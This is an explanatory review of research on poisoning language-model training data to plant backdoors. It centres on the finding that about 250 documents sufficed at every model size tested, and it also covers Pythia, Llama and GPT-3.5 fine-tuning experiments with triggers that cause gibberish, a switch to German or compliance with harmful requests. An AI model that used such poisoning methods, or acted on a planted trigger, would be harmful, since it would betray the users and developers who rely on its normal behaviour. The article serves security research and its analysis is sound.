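# Near-constant numbers of poisoned documents and the backdooring of larger language models

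## Data poisoning, backdoors and why attacks were measured as a percentage

Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. It is a concern for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because their developers train them on far more text than anyone could read, most of it from the public web. Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen word or situation. Work on backdoors planted through web text usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged that assumption with a simple attack that needed about 250 documents at every model size tested.

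### How a model is trained and where outsiders can reach the data

A language model works on tokens, units of text averaging roughly three quarters of an English word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that training adjusts. A model may have anywhere from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a stretch of text, and the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The developer repeats this in batches over the whole corpus. The model learns grammar, facts and writing styles this way, and it can also learn a pattern that an attacker has written into some documents. If a certain string is always followed by nonsense, predicting nonsense after it lowers the error like any other correct prediction.

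A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so post-training turns it into a usable one in several steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests with good answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, to make the better kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score, such as a command that did what the user asked. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes this order, with "midtraining" and an extension to longer inputs between pretraining and post-training.

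Outsiders can reach pretraining data much more easily than post-training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, write a post on Reddit or fill a website with text, and that pretraining corpora are too large for people to check by hand. Companies select and often manually verify their post-training data, which makes it harder to reach, although an attacker who did reach it could do more with it. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Much of what shapes a current model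 therefore happens after pretraining, and a backdoor planted in web text has to survive those later stages.

### Backdoors and their measurement

The input that activates a backdoor is its trigger. It may be a rare string of characters that the attacker must later get into the model's input, or text that occurs there naturally. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using file paths that contain a company's name as the natural trigger. The triggered behaviour can range from printing gibberish to running a command on the user's machine. Without the trigger, the model should behave like an unpoisoned one, so ordinary tests of quality and safety can miss the backdoor. Some poisoning uses no trigger. Zhang and colleagues also tried to make models prefer one product to another for every user.

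Researchers usually report a backdoor's strength as its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. The rate depends on what the experimenters count as a success. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one response contained the planted command, reasoning that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Sampling one response per prompt gives a lower rate for the same model, so success rates from different papers are often not comparable.

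The size of an attack has two measures, and most of the dispute turns on the difference between them. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents in the training data. The poisoning rate is their share of it, here in tokens. One converts into the other through the length of the documents and the size of the corpus:

poisoning rate = (poison count × tokens per poisoned document) ÷ tokens in the corpus

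Zhang and colleagues defined their attacker by the share of the training corpus it could poison. In most of their experiments that share was 0.1%, or one billion tokens of the attacker's choice for every trillion in the corpus. The attacker did not know the model's design, had no control over post-training and could not choose where the poisoned documents fell in the training order. Two years later, Hu and colleagues still limited their attacker to 0.1% of the full corpus.

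Percentages allow comparison between datasets of different sizes. They also fit the idea of dilution, in which adding clean text weakens the effect of planted text. Each adjustment of the parameters averages over a batch of documents, so one would expect a poisoned document to count for less when more clean ones surround it. However, this reasoning leaves out what the clean documents contain, which may matter more. If the trigger is a string that never appears in clean text, the clean documents contain no examples of it followed by normal behaviour, and it is not obvious how strongly they would undo the association between the trigger and the planted behaviour.

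The early pretraining experiments could not show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained every model, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning budget of 0.1% was 100 million tokens in every run. Hu and colleagues also used 100 billion tokens for all their model sizes. Souly and colleagues report a similar gap in papers on post-training attacks, which often gave a ratio and never examined how success changes as the mixture of clean and poisoned data varies.

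### Why the corpus grows with the model

In real development, larger models get more text. The standard reason comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computation should divide it between a bigger model and more training data. They trained over 400 models and fitted the final prediction error L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

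L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even with a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the corpus grows. Computation C is roughly 6ND, so with C fixed, adding parameters means training on fewer tokens. The error is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If the two exponents are equal, this reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which doesn't depend on C, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for small and large compute budgets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-derives the result and notes that the fitted exponents are close. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their prediction, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Researchers call training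 at this ratio compute-optimal or Chinchilla-optimal.

Before that paper, corpus size and model size were only loosely connected. Hoffmann and colleagues list five large models, with 137 to 530 billion parameters, that were all trained on between 168 and 300 billion tokens. Earlier advice was to use a tenfold increase in computation for a model 5.5 times larger and a corpus only 1.8 times larger. Under the compute-optimal rule, both grow by a factor of about 3.2. An attacker who must poison a fixed percentage of the corpus therefore needs more poisoned documents under the newer rule for the same increase in computation.

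Developers have since gone well past 20 tokens per parameter. Those who expect a model to be used heavily often train a smaller one on more tokens, because it is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Llama-3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, or about 15 trillion tokens.

### The argument that growth protects models

Together, these points lead to a reassuring argument, which Souly and colleagues present as an implication of the percentage assumption. Zhang and colleagues did not make this argument. They thought a real attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data, and they treated the effect of model size as an open question. The argument has the following steps:

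1. An attack succeeds only if poisoned text makes up at least a certain fixed share of the training data.
2. An outsider can get only a bounded amount of text into the corpus.
3. Corpora grow as models grow.
4. **Therefore** attacks get harder with scale, and beyond some corpus size a given outsider cannot succeed at all.

The argument is valid, because if the required share is r and the outsider can place b tokens, the attack can work only on corpora of at most b/r tokens. If the required share is 0.1%, an outsider who can place 10 million tokens (about 6,000 documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length that Souly and colleagues used) could successfully attack a corpus of at most 10 billion tokens. That is less than the 12 billion tokens that the compute-optimal rule assigns to a model with 600 million parameters.

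The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise. The table shows what that premise implies by giving the number of 1,680-token documents an attacker would need at two poisoning rates. The lower rate, 0.001%, is the smallest at which Zhang and colleagues saw a clear lasting effect, and they saw it only for their simplest attack.

| Corpus | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents needed at 0.001% |
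|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (compute-optimal for 600 million parameters) | about 7,100 | about 70 |
| 260 billion tokens (compute-optimal for 13 billion parameters) | about 155,000 | about 1,500 |
| 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | about 830,000 | about 8,300 |
| 15 trillion tokens (roughly Llama-3 8B) | about 9 million | about 89,000 |

In the bottom row of the middle column, the attacker has to write 15 billion tokens, or about 11 billion words if the text were ordinary English, and get all of it past whatever data selection the developer applies. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers worked on the 250-document study, calls the percentage assumption unrealistic because experiments built on it include volumes of poisoned text that would probably never exist. The numbers could mean that large models are harder to poison or that a percentage is the wrong unit, and arithmetic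 alone is not enough to determine which.

The argument reflects a more general intuition that an adversary can exploit a system only as far as the adversary's own resources allow. Someone who writes a millionth of the text should get about a millionth of the influence. Data poisoning is a case of what *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls adversarial Goodhart. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control, and in the adversarial variety another agent with different goals causes the collapse. A developer wants a useful model but trains for a proxy, accurate prediction of collected text. The proxy works well when the people who write that text aren't trying to manipulate the training run, but a poisoner is.

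Manheim and Garrabrant do not claim that the adversary's resources limit the damage, and one of their models gives a reason not to assume they do. In that model, a regulator selects on a metric equal to its goal plus some unrelated quantity X. An agent who knows this selects on a metric equal to its own goal multiplied by X. If X is noise around zero, the agent's selection would achieve nothing alone. But the regulator's selection favours cases with high X, and among those cases the agent's metric rises with its goal, so even weak selection by the agent can hijack the regulator's. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives the simpler example of aspiring basketball players who lie about their height. Lying takes almost no effort, and it works because somebody else is selecting hard for tall players. A limit on what the adversary puts in therefore limits the effect only if the system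 responds in proportion, which the first premise assumes.

The other two premises are stronger, but both have limits. Text is easy to produce, so the bound in the second premise must come mainly from access. As Anthropic points out, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. The third premise describes the past decade well, but if progress now depends more on post-training, pretraining corpora need not keep growing as fast.

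If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs grows as D^γ, where D is the size of the corpus, the first premise of the optimistic argument is that γ = 1. A corpus 100 times larger then needs 100 times as many poisoned documents. With γ = ½ it needs ten times as many, and a bounded attacker still falls behind, but more slowly. With γ = 0 the count never changes, and an attacker who can poison a small corpus can poison a large one with the same documents. The attacker's leverage is the number of training tokens in the corpus for each poisoned token a successful attack needs. Leverage stays at 1,000 if the required share is always 0.1%, but grows in proportion to the corpus if the required count is constant.

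Estimating γ is hard because compute-optimal training enlarges the model and the corpus together. Souly and colleagues note that more clean text may dilute the poison while a larger model learns more from each example. The number of poisoned documents an attack needs could therefore stay constant because these two effects happen to cancel. The experiments have to establish whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data and, if it does not, whether an outsider with a fixed budget stays equally effective as corpora grow or becomes more effective.

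## The pretraining experiment with 250 documents

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data. They kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew with the model. If the assumption holds, a number of documents just sufficient to poison the smallest corpus should fail on the largest, which was over 20 times the size. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. They describe their runs as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time.

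### The models and the planted behaviour

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on roughly the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the compute-optimal amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each of the resulting 24 configurations with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models. A seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the model's starting parameters, so repeating runs with different seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

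The series probably stops at 13 billion parameters because of the cost of training. If training computation is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, one run of the largest model takes roughly 470 times as much computation as a run of the smallest. The largest model is still modest in size, since Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters in 2022. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold as models grow.

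Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (a short made-up keyword), then a long run of random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the keyword and behave normally otherwise. Zhang and colleagues had used the same attack, which researchers call denial of service because it makes the model useless to anyone who encounters the trigger. Anthropic gives the example of someone putting the keyword on a website so that models produce gibberish when they retrieve its contents.

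Souly and colleagues chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it during pretraining. Many backdoors that are more worrying have no visible effect at that stage. A trigger meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, for example, makes no visible difference until after safety training, because a model fresh from pretraining has not learned to refuse anything and continues a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. Similarly, experimenters can reliably measure insecure code only after fine-tuning the model to write code. Gibberish is abnormal at every stage, so the researchers could track the backdoor throughout each run.

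Choosing gibberish also made the attacker's task easy, because the model has to learn when to produce it but doesn't have to learn any specific text. Souly and colleagues class gibberish as a trivial case, in which the trigger makes the model's normal distribution of text collapse. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety guardrails.

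The trigger was also easy, because the made-up keyword would almost never appear in ordinary text. An attacker who used a common phrase would have to overcome many clean examples of that phrase followed by normal writing, and the number of these examples would grow with the corpus. The experiment therefore tested dilution by clean data in a case where one would expect it to have the least effect.

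### Measuring gibberish

The researchers measured the attack with perplexity, a standard gauge of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model assigned probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens of a passage, the passage's perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ))

If the model gives every token probability 1/k, the perplexity is exactly k, so one can read perplexity as the number of equally likely options the model had at each step. Perplexity is low for fluent writing, where most words follow fairly naturally from the ones before, and high for a string of random tokens.

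At regular intervals during training, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 excerpts of clean text that it had not trained on. The model continued each excerpt twice, once without the trigger and once with it added at the end. They measured the backdoor's effect as the average perplexity of the triggered continuations minus that of the normal ones. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had noticeably deteriorated at that level. The normal continuations stayed between about 25 and 50 for the smallest model and under about 30 for the two largest, so a rise of 50 at least doubles the perplexity.

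The threshold is a judgement about how bad text has to look, but its exact value has little effect on the results because the successful attacks went far past it. In one example from the fully trained 13-billion-parameter model, the prompt is the opening of a medical paper. The model normally continues with a fluent sentence about reducing the dose of immunosuppressant drugs, but when the trigger is added, it produces fragments of words and symbols from several languages.

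High perplexity is only weak evidence of a backdoor early in a run. In the smallest model, the perplexity of triggered continuations started at 200 to 350, before the model had seen enough poisoned text to learn anything from it, and then fell to between 50 and 100. The sign of a backdoor is a later rise in perplexity.

A rise in average perplexity also differs from the attack success rate that other papers report. According to Anthropic's summary, the success rate stays constant across model sizes, but the from-scratch runs did not measure how often triggered prompts made a model break down. An average of 300 could come from a model that always produces moderately strange text or from one that sometimes produces very strange text.

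### Success at 250 documents and failure at 100

None of the models trained with 100 poisoned documents acquired the backdoor. With 250 or 500, models of every size did, and at the end of compute-optimal training the rise in perplexity was above 200 in each case. Continuations without the trigger stayed normal throughout.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016%, or about one in 620,000, of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The same calculation for all eight corpora gives the following poisoning rates.

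| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Rate with 100 documents (failed) | Rate with 250 documents (succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0007% | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0008% | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0002% | 0.0005% |
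| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

No single threshold percentage of poisoned data fits the results in this table. The attack failed at 0.0028% on the smallest corpus but succeeded on the largest at 0.00016%, a rate about 17 times lower. The same conflict appears within a single model size. With the 2-billion-parameter model, the attack failed at 0.0008% (100 documents in a small corpus) but succeeded at 0.0005% (250 documents in a large one).

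The older results also fit a near-constant count reasonably well, rather than a fixed percentage. The lowest rate at which Zhang and colleagues found a clear lasting effect was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million poisoned tokens. That is six times the percentage that sufficed for the 13-billion-parameter model here, but only a little more than twice as many tokens. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues measured what was left of the backdoor after post-training, which is a harder test. Souly and colleagues measured these models straight after pretraining, and they say they demonstrated no attack that survives realistic post-training.

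The number 250 is less precise than it sounds in retellings. It was the middle of the three values tested. The true minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and it could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5 without changing any success or failure in the table. That factor is still small compared with the growth of the corpus, which was almost 22-fold along the compute-optimal series. If the required count grew as a power of corpus size along that series, the exponent would have to be below ln 2.5 / ln 21.7, or about 0.3. A requirement for a fixed percentage of the corpus would mean an exponent of 1.

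### When the backdoors appeared

The course of each run gives more detailed evidence than its final result. The poisoned documents were spread evenly on average, so halfway through training, for example, all models with the same total number of poisoned documents had trained on the same expected number of them, but the larger models had trained on far more clean text. If clean text weakened the poison in proportion to its amount, the backdoor should have emerged much later in the larger models or not at all.

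Anthropic's chart of the runs with 250 documents shows roughly when perplexity began to rise for each model size. The last two columns convert that point into the number of poisoned documents and the number of tokens the model had seen by then.

| Parameters | Share of training completed | Poisoned documents seen | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | about 75% | about 190 | about 9 billion |
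| 2 billion | about 45% | about 110 | about 18 billion |
| 7 billion | 55–60% | about 140–150 | about 80 billion |
| 13 billion | 55–60% | about 140–150 | about 150 billion |

When its backdoor emerged, the largest model had trained on about 17 times as much text as the smallest had when its own emerged, but on somewhat fewer poisoned documents. The percentages are read off curves that vary between seeds, so the order of the four models matters less than the narrow range they fall in.

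With 500 documents, the four models agreed more closely. All showed almost nothing for the first 20 to 25% of training, then climbed steeply together and finished with rises between about 355 and 460. They had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents when the climb began, close to the number in the runs with 250. The comparison is informative for the 13-billion-parameter model because only the density of the poison differed. There was one poisoned document per 520 million tokens or so with 500 documents and one per billion or so with 250, yet the backdoor appeared after roughly 100 to 150 poisoned documents in both cases.

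The timing also suggests why 100 documents failed. In the larger models, the attack's effect started to climb just after the point where the runs with 100 documents had used all their poisoned data. The effect went from invisible to strong fairly abruptly, so having slightly too few documents could make an attack look impossible. An experiment with 150 documents would have helped to locate the minimum.

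"Near-constant" describes the strength of the backdoor less exactly at 250 documents. The three larger models ended with rises of roughly 400 to 500, and the smallest with about 240. The smallest model had the highest poisoning rate, but its backdoor was the weakest and the last to appear, which is the opposite of what the percentage assumption predicts. This would be expected if small models need more examples to learn the same thing, and that possibility complicates the whole result.

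### Model size and corpus size changed together

In the compute-optimal series, larger models also trained on more clean text. The extra clean text could still have diluted the poison, with the number of poisoned documents needed staying about the same because larger models were easier to poison. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work on fine-tuning that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning.

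A simple formula makes the ambiguity clearer. Suppose the number of poisoned documents n that an attack needs depends on the corpus size D and the number of parameters N as follows:

n = c × D^γ / N^δ

Here c is a constant, γ measures dilution as before, and δ measures how much a larger model reduces the number of examples needed. Under compute-optimal training D = 20N, so n grows as N^(γ−δ), and a flat count implies that γ and δ are about equal. Both could be zero, in which case neither corpus size nor model size matters. They could also both be ½, and then making the corpus alone 100 times larger would raise the required count tenfold, while making the model 100 times larger as well would bring it back down.

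If a developer keeps to the compute-optimal ratio, the attacker needs the same number of documents at every model size in both cases. The cases differ when the developer trains a small model on much more text. Llama-3 8B, at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, has about 95 times the compute-optimal amount of data for its size. Those extra tokens give no protection if γ is zero, but they raise the number of documents an attacker needs by a factor of almost ten if γ is ½.

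The runs on half and double the usual data give direct evidence about γ, because they change the corpus size while keeping the model size fixed. For each of the two model sizes, 100 documents were too few on the smallest corpus, and 250 were enough on a corpus four times larger. The required number of documents therefore grew by less than 2.5 times while the corpus grew fourfold. This puts γ below ln 2.5 / ln 4, or about 0.66, which rules out proportional dilution for these two models.

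The timing of the climb narrows this a little further. In the 600-million-parameter models, the climb came after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents on all three corpora, and in the 2-billion-parameter models after about 100 to 200. Even if the corpus caused the whole twofold spread in the second range, γ would be at most about ½. It is probably lower, because the spread also includes variation between seeds and the width of the climb itself, and Anthropic's charts show no obvious shift from one corpus to the next.

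But the corpus sizes span only a fourfold range. If γ were ¼, a corpus four times larger would require only about 1.4 times as many poisoned documents, a difference that would be easy to miss with three seeds and noisy curves. A corpus 100 times larger would require more than three times as many. The half and double runs also cover only the two smaller models, at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. They are good evidence that poisoning doesn't require a fixed percentage of the corpus, but much weaker evidence that the amount of clean text makes no difference. The paper's resumed-pretraining and fine-tuning experiments vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data more widely.

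Souly and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they discuss earlier work, saying that model size may make poisoning more effective if extra clean data has at least a small dampening effect. Elsewhere they write as if the question were settled, most clearly in the abstract, where they say that attacks need a near-constant number of documents "regardless of dataset size". That is a fair description of the compute-optimal results, but the from-scratch runs don't support it as a general claim about training a model of a given size on more clean text.

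### The researchers' cautions and the press reports

The institutions that ran the study mostly described it carefully. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* limits the result to "every model we tested" and says poisoning could be more feasible than people had believed. Anthropic limits its main claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, and says it does not know whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also says attackers still have to get their documents into a training corpus and design backdoors that withstand post-training.

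Some coverage dropped these conditions. According to AND Magazine's *Why We Should Be Worried About AI*, 250 documents can permanently corrupt any AI model, and a developer can remove the backdoor only by retraining from scratch. The article supports this with a quoted line, "Untraining is impossible", that appears in neither the paper nor Anthropic's post. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* is milder but also says malicious inputs can stay in a system indefinitely.

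The from-scratch experiment provides no evidence that the backdoor is permanent. The researchers spread the poison throughout each run and measured the models during and at the end of pretraining, so there was no long stretch of clean training in which a backdoor could fade. When they continued training on clean data in other experiments, the backdoor weakened. In *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* (Nolan, 2025), Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, one of the paper's authors, also mentioned preliminary evidence that further training on curated, clean data helps to reduce the effects of earlier poisoning.

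The claim about "any" model is harder to judge, since nobody has run the same experiment on a model as large as a leading commercial system. Nolan writes that the same small number of files affected the largest models on the market, but the largest model the researchers trained from scratch for the study had 13 billion parameters. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* makes a related mistake by listing Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models that began to produce nonsense after 250 documents. Souly and colleagues did use both, but they fine-tuned the finished models to plant other behaviours. A reader of the TechRadar article could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the researchers had poisoned a well-known commercial product during pretraining.

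The Decoder gave a more accurate account, which included the 72 models, the failure at 100 documents and the low risk of the behaviour. It also reported that raising the number of documents from 250 to 500 made no difference, but that is true only of whether the attack succeeded. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared much earlier in training and the smallest model reached the level of the others.

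The researchers themselves contributed to the looser reading. In a passage quoted by The Independent, Mavroudis and his co-author Chris Hicks put the required number at "around 250" regardless of the size of the model or training data, and said it would be relatively easy to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Writing the articles would be easy, but the experiment began with the documents already in the corpus, so it provides no evidence about how many would remain on Wikipedia long enough for a developer to collect them. The paper's discussion similarly concludes that attacks become easier as models scale up, on the grounds that a larger corpus offers more places to insert text while the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant. The researchers measured only the number of documents needed, not how easily an attacker could insert them.

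In Nolan's article, Mavroudis gives developers more modest advice, which is to stop assuming that a dataset's size alone will protect them. The experiment supports this advice even if dilution turns out to be real, because for any γ below 1, the share of the corpus that an attacker must poison falls as the corpus grows.

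## The resumed-pretraining and fine-tuning experiments

The from-scratch runs were strong evidence against the idea that a backdoor requires a fixed percentage of poisoned data, but they varied the amount of clean text only fourfold for any one model. Souly and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which they could change the number and percentage of poisoned samples separately. They resumed the pretraining of one existing model and fine-tuned two finished ones, on datasets that differed in size by a factor of 100. Each comparison used a single model, so a larger model could not offset any effect of the extra clean data.

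### Resuming the training of Pythia

Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, which also released checkpoints, copies of the models saved at many points in training. The checkpoints include the state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters to reduce errors, so researchers can load one and continue training almost exactly as the original run did. Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from about halfway, after 71,000 of its 143,000 batches. Each batch held 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens.

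The poisoned documents trained the model to switch from English to German after the trigger. Like gibberish, this behaviour is visible during pretraining, but it requires the model to produce German text, not just incoherent text. It is also easy to score objectively, and greater capability alone doesn't raise a model's score. The attack success rate is the share of triggered continuations that change language. The researchers also checked that the model stayed in English without the trigger and after a similar-looking but different one.

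The experiments varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth). The paper gives the resulting poisoning rates as 0.1% to 5%, but the settings it lists imply rates from 2% (10% of every fifth batch) to 50% (half of every batch). The exact range is therefore uncertain, although it was wide on either reading. The paper also gives the length of the runs as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another.

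When the researchers plotted the success rate against the number of poisoned samples seen so far, the curves for different poisoning rates largely overlapped. At any given count, a run with a lower poisoning rate had read more clean text. If each clean batch had undone part of what the model learned from the last poisoned one, the low-rate runs would have had lower success rates at the same count. With the same share of poison in each poisoned batch, the model needed the same number of poisoned samples whether those batches came at every step or at every fifth.

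Clean batches without the trigger may have done little to undo the backdoor, but at most four of them, about 8 million tokens, separated one poisoned batch from the next. The experiment therefore varied the amount of clean text very little, although it varied the percentage widely. In the from-scratch runs with 13 billion parameters, the average gap between poisoned documents equalled roughly 250 to 500 Pythia batches. Pythia's backdoor faded over thousands of steps of clean training, so a gap of four would hardly show the effect. Even a run of 300 steps covers only about 0.2% of Pythia's full training.

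### Many poisoned samples in one batch

The overlap was imperfect. When poisoned batches contained a higher proportion of poisoned samples, the model needed more poisoned samples in total to reach the same success rate.

In each gradient step, the model is adjusted once, by the average of the corrections from all the samples in a batch. Those corrections start from the same parameters, so if 100 samples already push the model towards German after the trigger, another 400 mostly repeat the same push. If the 400 came in later batches, the model would make several adjustments, each building on the last. Souly and colleagues therefore suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data, a hypothesis they leave for others to investigate.

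Their own curves offer some support. A batch that is half poisoned contains about 512 poisoned samples, and one that is 10% poisoned contains about 102. If only the number of samples mattered, the denser batches would have planted the backdoor in about a fifth of the steps. They needed only slightly fewer steps, so most of the extra samples made little difference. In this very dense range, the number of poisoned steps predicts success better than the number of poisoned samples.

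That result is odd for a paper whose main claim is about the number of samples, but it barely weakens the claim in practice. An outsider's documents would be scattered through a huge corpus, so two of them would rarely fall in the same batch. Each document would then contribute to its own step, and counting documents would be nearly the same as counting steps. Souly and colleagues also expect no such loss of efficiency in realistic attacks.

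### Poisoning at three points in pretraining

To test whether longer clean training makes a model more resistant to poisoning, the researchers loaded three Pythia checkpoints, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens). They trained each checkpoint on ten batches in which every sample was poisoned. They used the same learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the parameters, for all three because Pythia's original schedule lowered it as training went on.

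All three checkpoints reached a high success rate after four poisoned batches. If the required amount of poison had grown in proportion to the clean text already used in training, the last checkpoint would have needed about four times as much as the first. With the original learning rates, the number of batches was roughly the same, but the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

Each additional batch adds 1,024 samples, so the measurement would not show a difference of a few hundred. The poisoned samples also came in one block after all the clean text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that earlier clean training does not make this backdoor much harder to learn, but it does not test the effect of clean text between or after the poisoned samples.

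Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned samples, far more than the 250 documents used in the from-scratch runs. The two attacks differ in several ways, but the hypothesis about sequential steps would explain much of the gap, since four batches update the model only four times. The figure of 250 applies to one backdoor and one way of spreading the documents, so it is not a general constant.

### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

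The fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of clean data much more. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Most of each dataset was ordinary instructions with helpful answers. For every poisoned sample, they included a harmful request without the trigger, answered by a refusal. They trained on each dataset once, in batches of 32, and repeated each setting five times.

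The dataset ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 samples in total. When the poisoned samples were scattered at random, their number largely determined the success rate, and the hundredfold increase in data made little difference. The models still refused almost all harmful requests without the trigger. However, the added data consisted of ordinary instructions. The number of examples of refusals, which bear most directly on the planted behaviour, stayed equal to the number of poisoned samples. Increasing these examples a hundredfold would have been a harder test of whether clean data dilutes the poison.

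Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again had little effect on the attack's success, but backdooring this model took more poisoned samples than backdooring Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German when it saw the trigger, using English questions and answers as clean data. The clean samples closely resembled the poisoned ones apart from the trigger and the language of the answer, so the extra data was more relevant than in the Llama experiment. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

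The fine-tuning results put a tighter limit on γ, the exponent for how the required count grows with the amount of data, than the from-scratch runs did. The required count rose by at most a factor of 1.8, from 50 to 90, while the dataset grew by a factor of 100, so γ was at most ln 1.8 / ln 100, or about 0.13. At that upper limit, a dataset a million times larger would require almost six times as many poisoned samples. The evidence for the largest dataset is thin, because cost limited the researchers to one run for most of the counts they tried. It also comes from fine-tuning a finished model on questions and answers, which are much less varied than a pretraining corpus.

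In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold in Llama models. They planted a backdoor with samples whose only answer was the word "Sure". The attack's success levelled off beyond about 50 poisoned samples, largely regardless of whether the dataset held 1,000 or 10,000 samples and whether the model had 1 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 also learned to say "Sure", but it usually did not go on to give the harmful answer.

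Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could hide the effect of dilution. The comparison between 1 and 8 billion parameters helps test this. If the required number of poisoned samples fell inversely with the square root of model size, the larger model would have needed only about a third as many as the smaller one. Tan and colleagues saw no such difference, but their results vary too much to rule out a weaker effect, and a one-word reply may be too easy to learn for any advantage of size to show.

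### Learning rate and order

The learning rate changed the number of poisoned samples required much more than the clean data did. Using the German backdoor and 1,000 samples in total, Souly and colleagues varied the learning-rate multiplier that OpenAI's service lets customers choose. About 20 poisoned samples were enough to pass 80% success at a multiplier of 16, but it took 90 at a multiplier of 1. Llama also needed more poisoned samples at lower learning rates.

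This is what one would expect if learning the backdoor means moving the parameters a certain distance, since smaller steps need more repetitions. It also makes models hard to compare, since two models can need different numbers of poisoned samples because of their sizes or only because their developers chose different learning rates. The number needed stays nearly constant across model sizes only when the rest of the training procedure is kept nearly the same.

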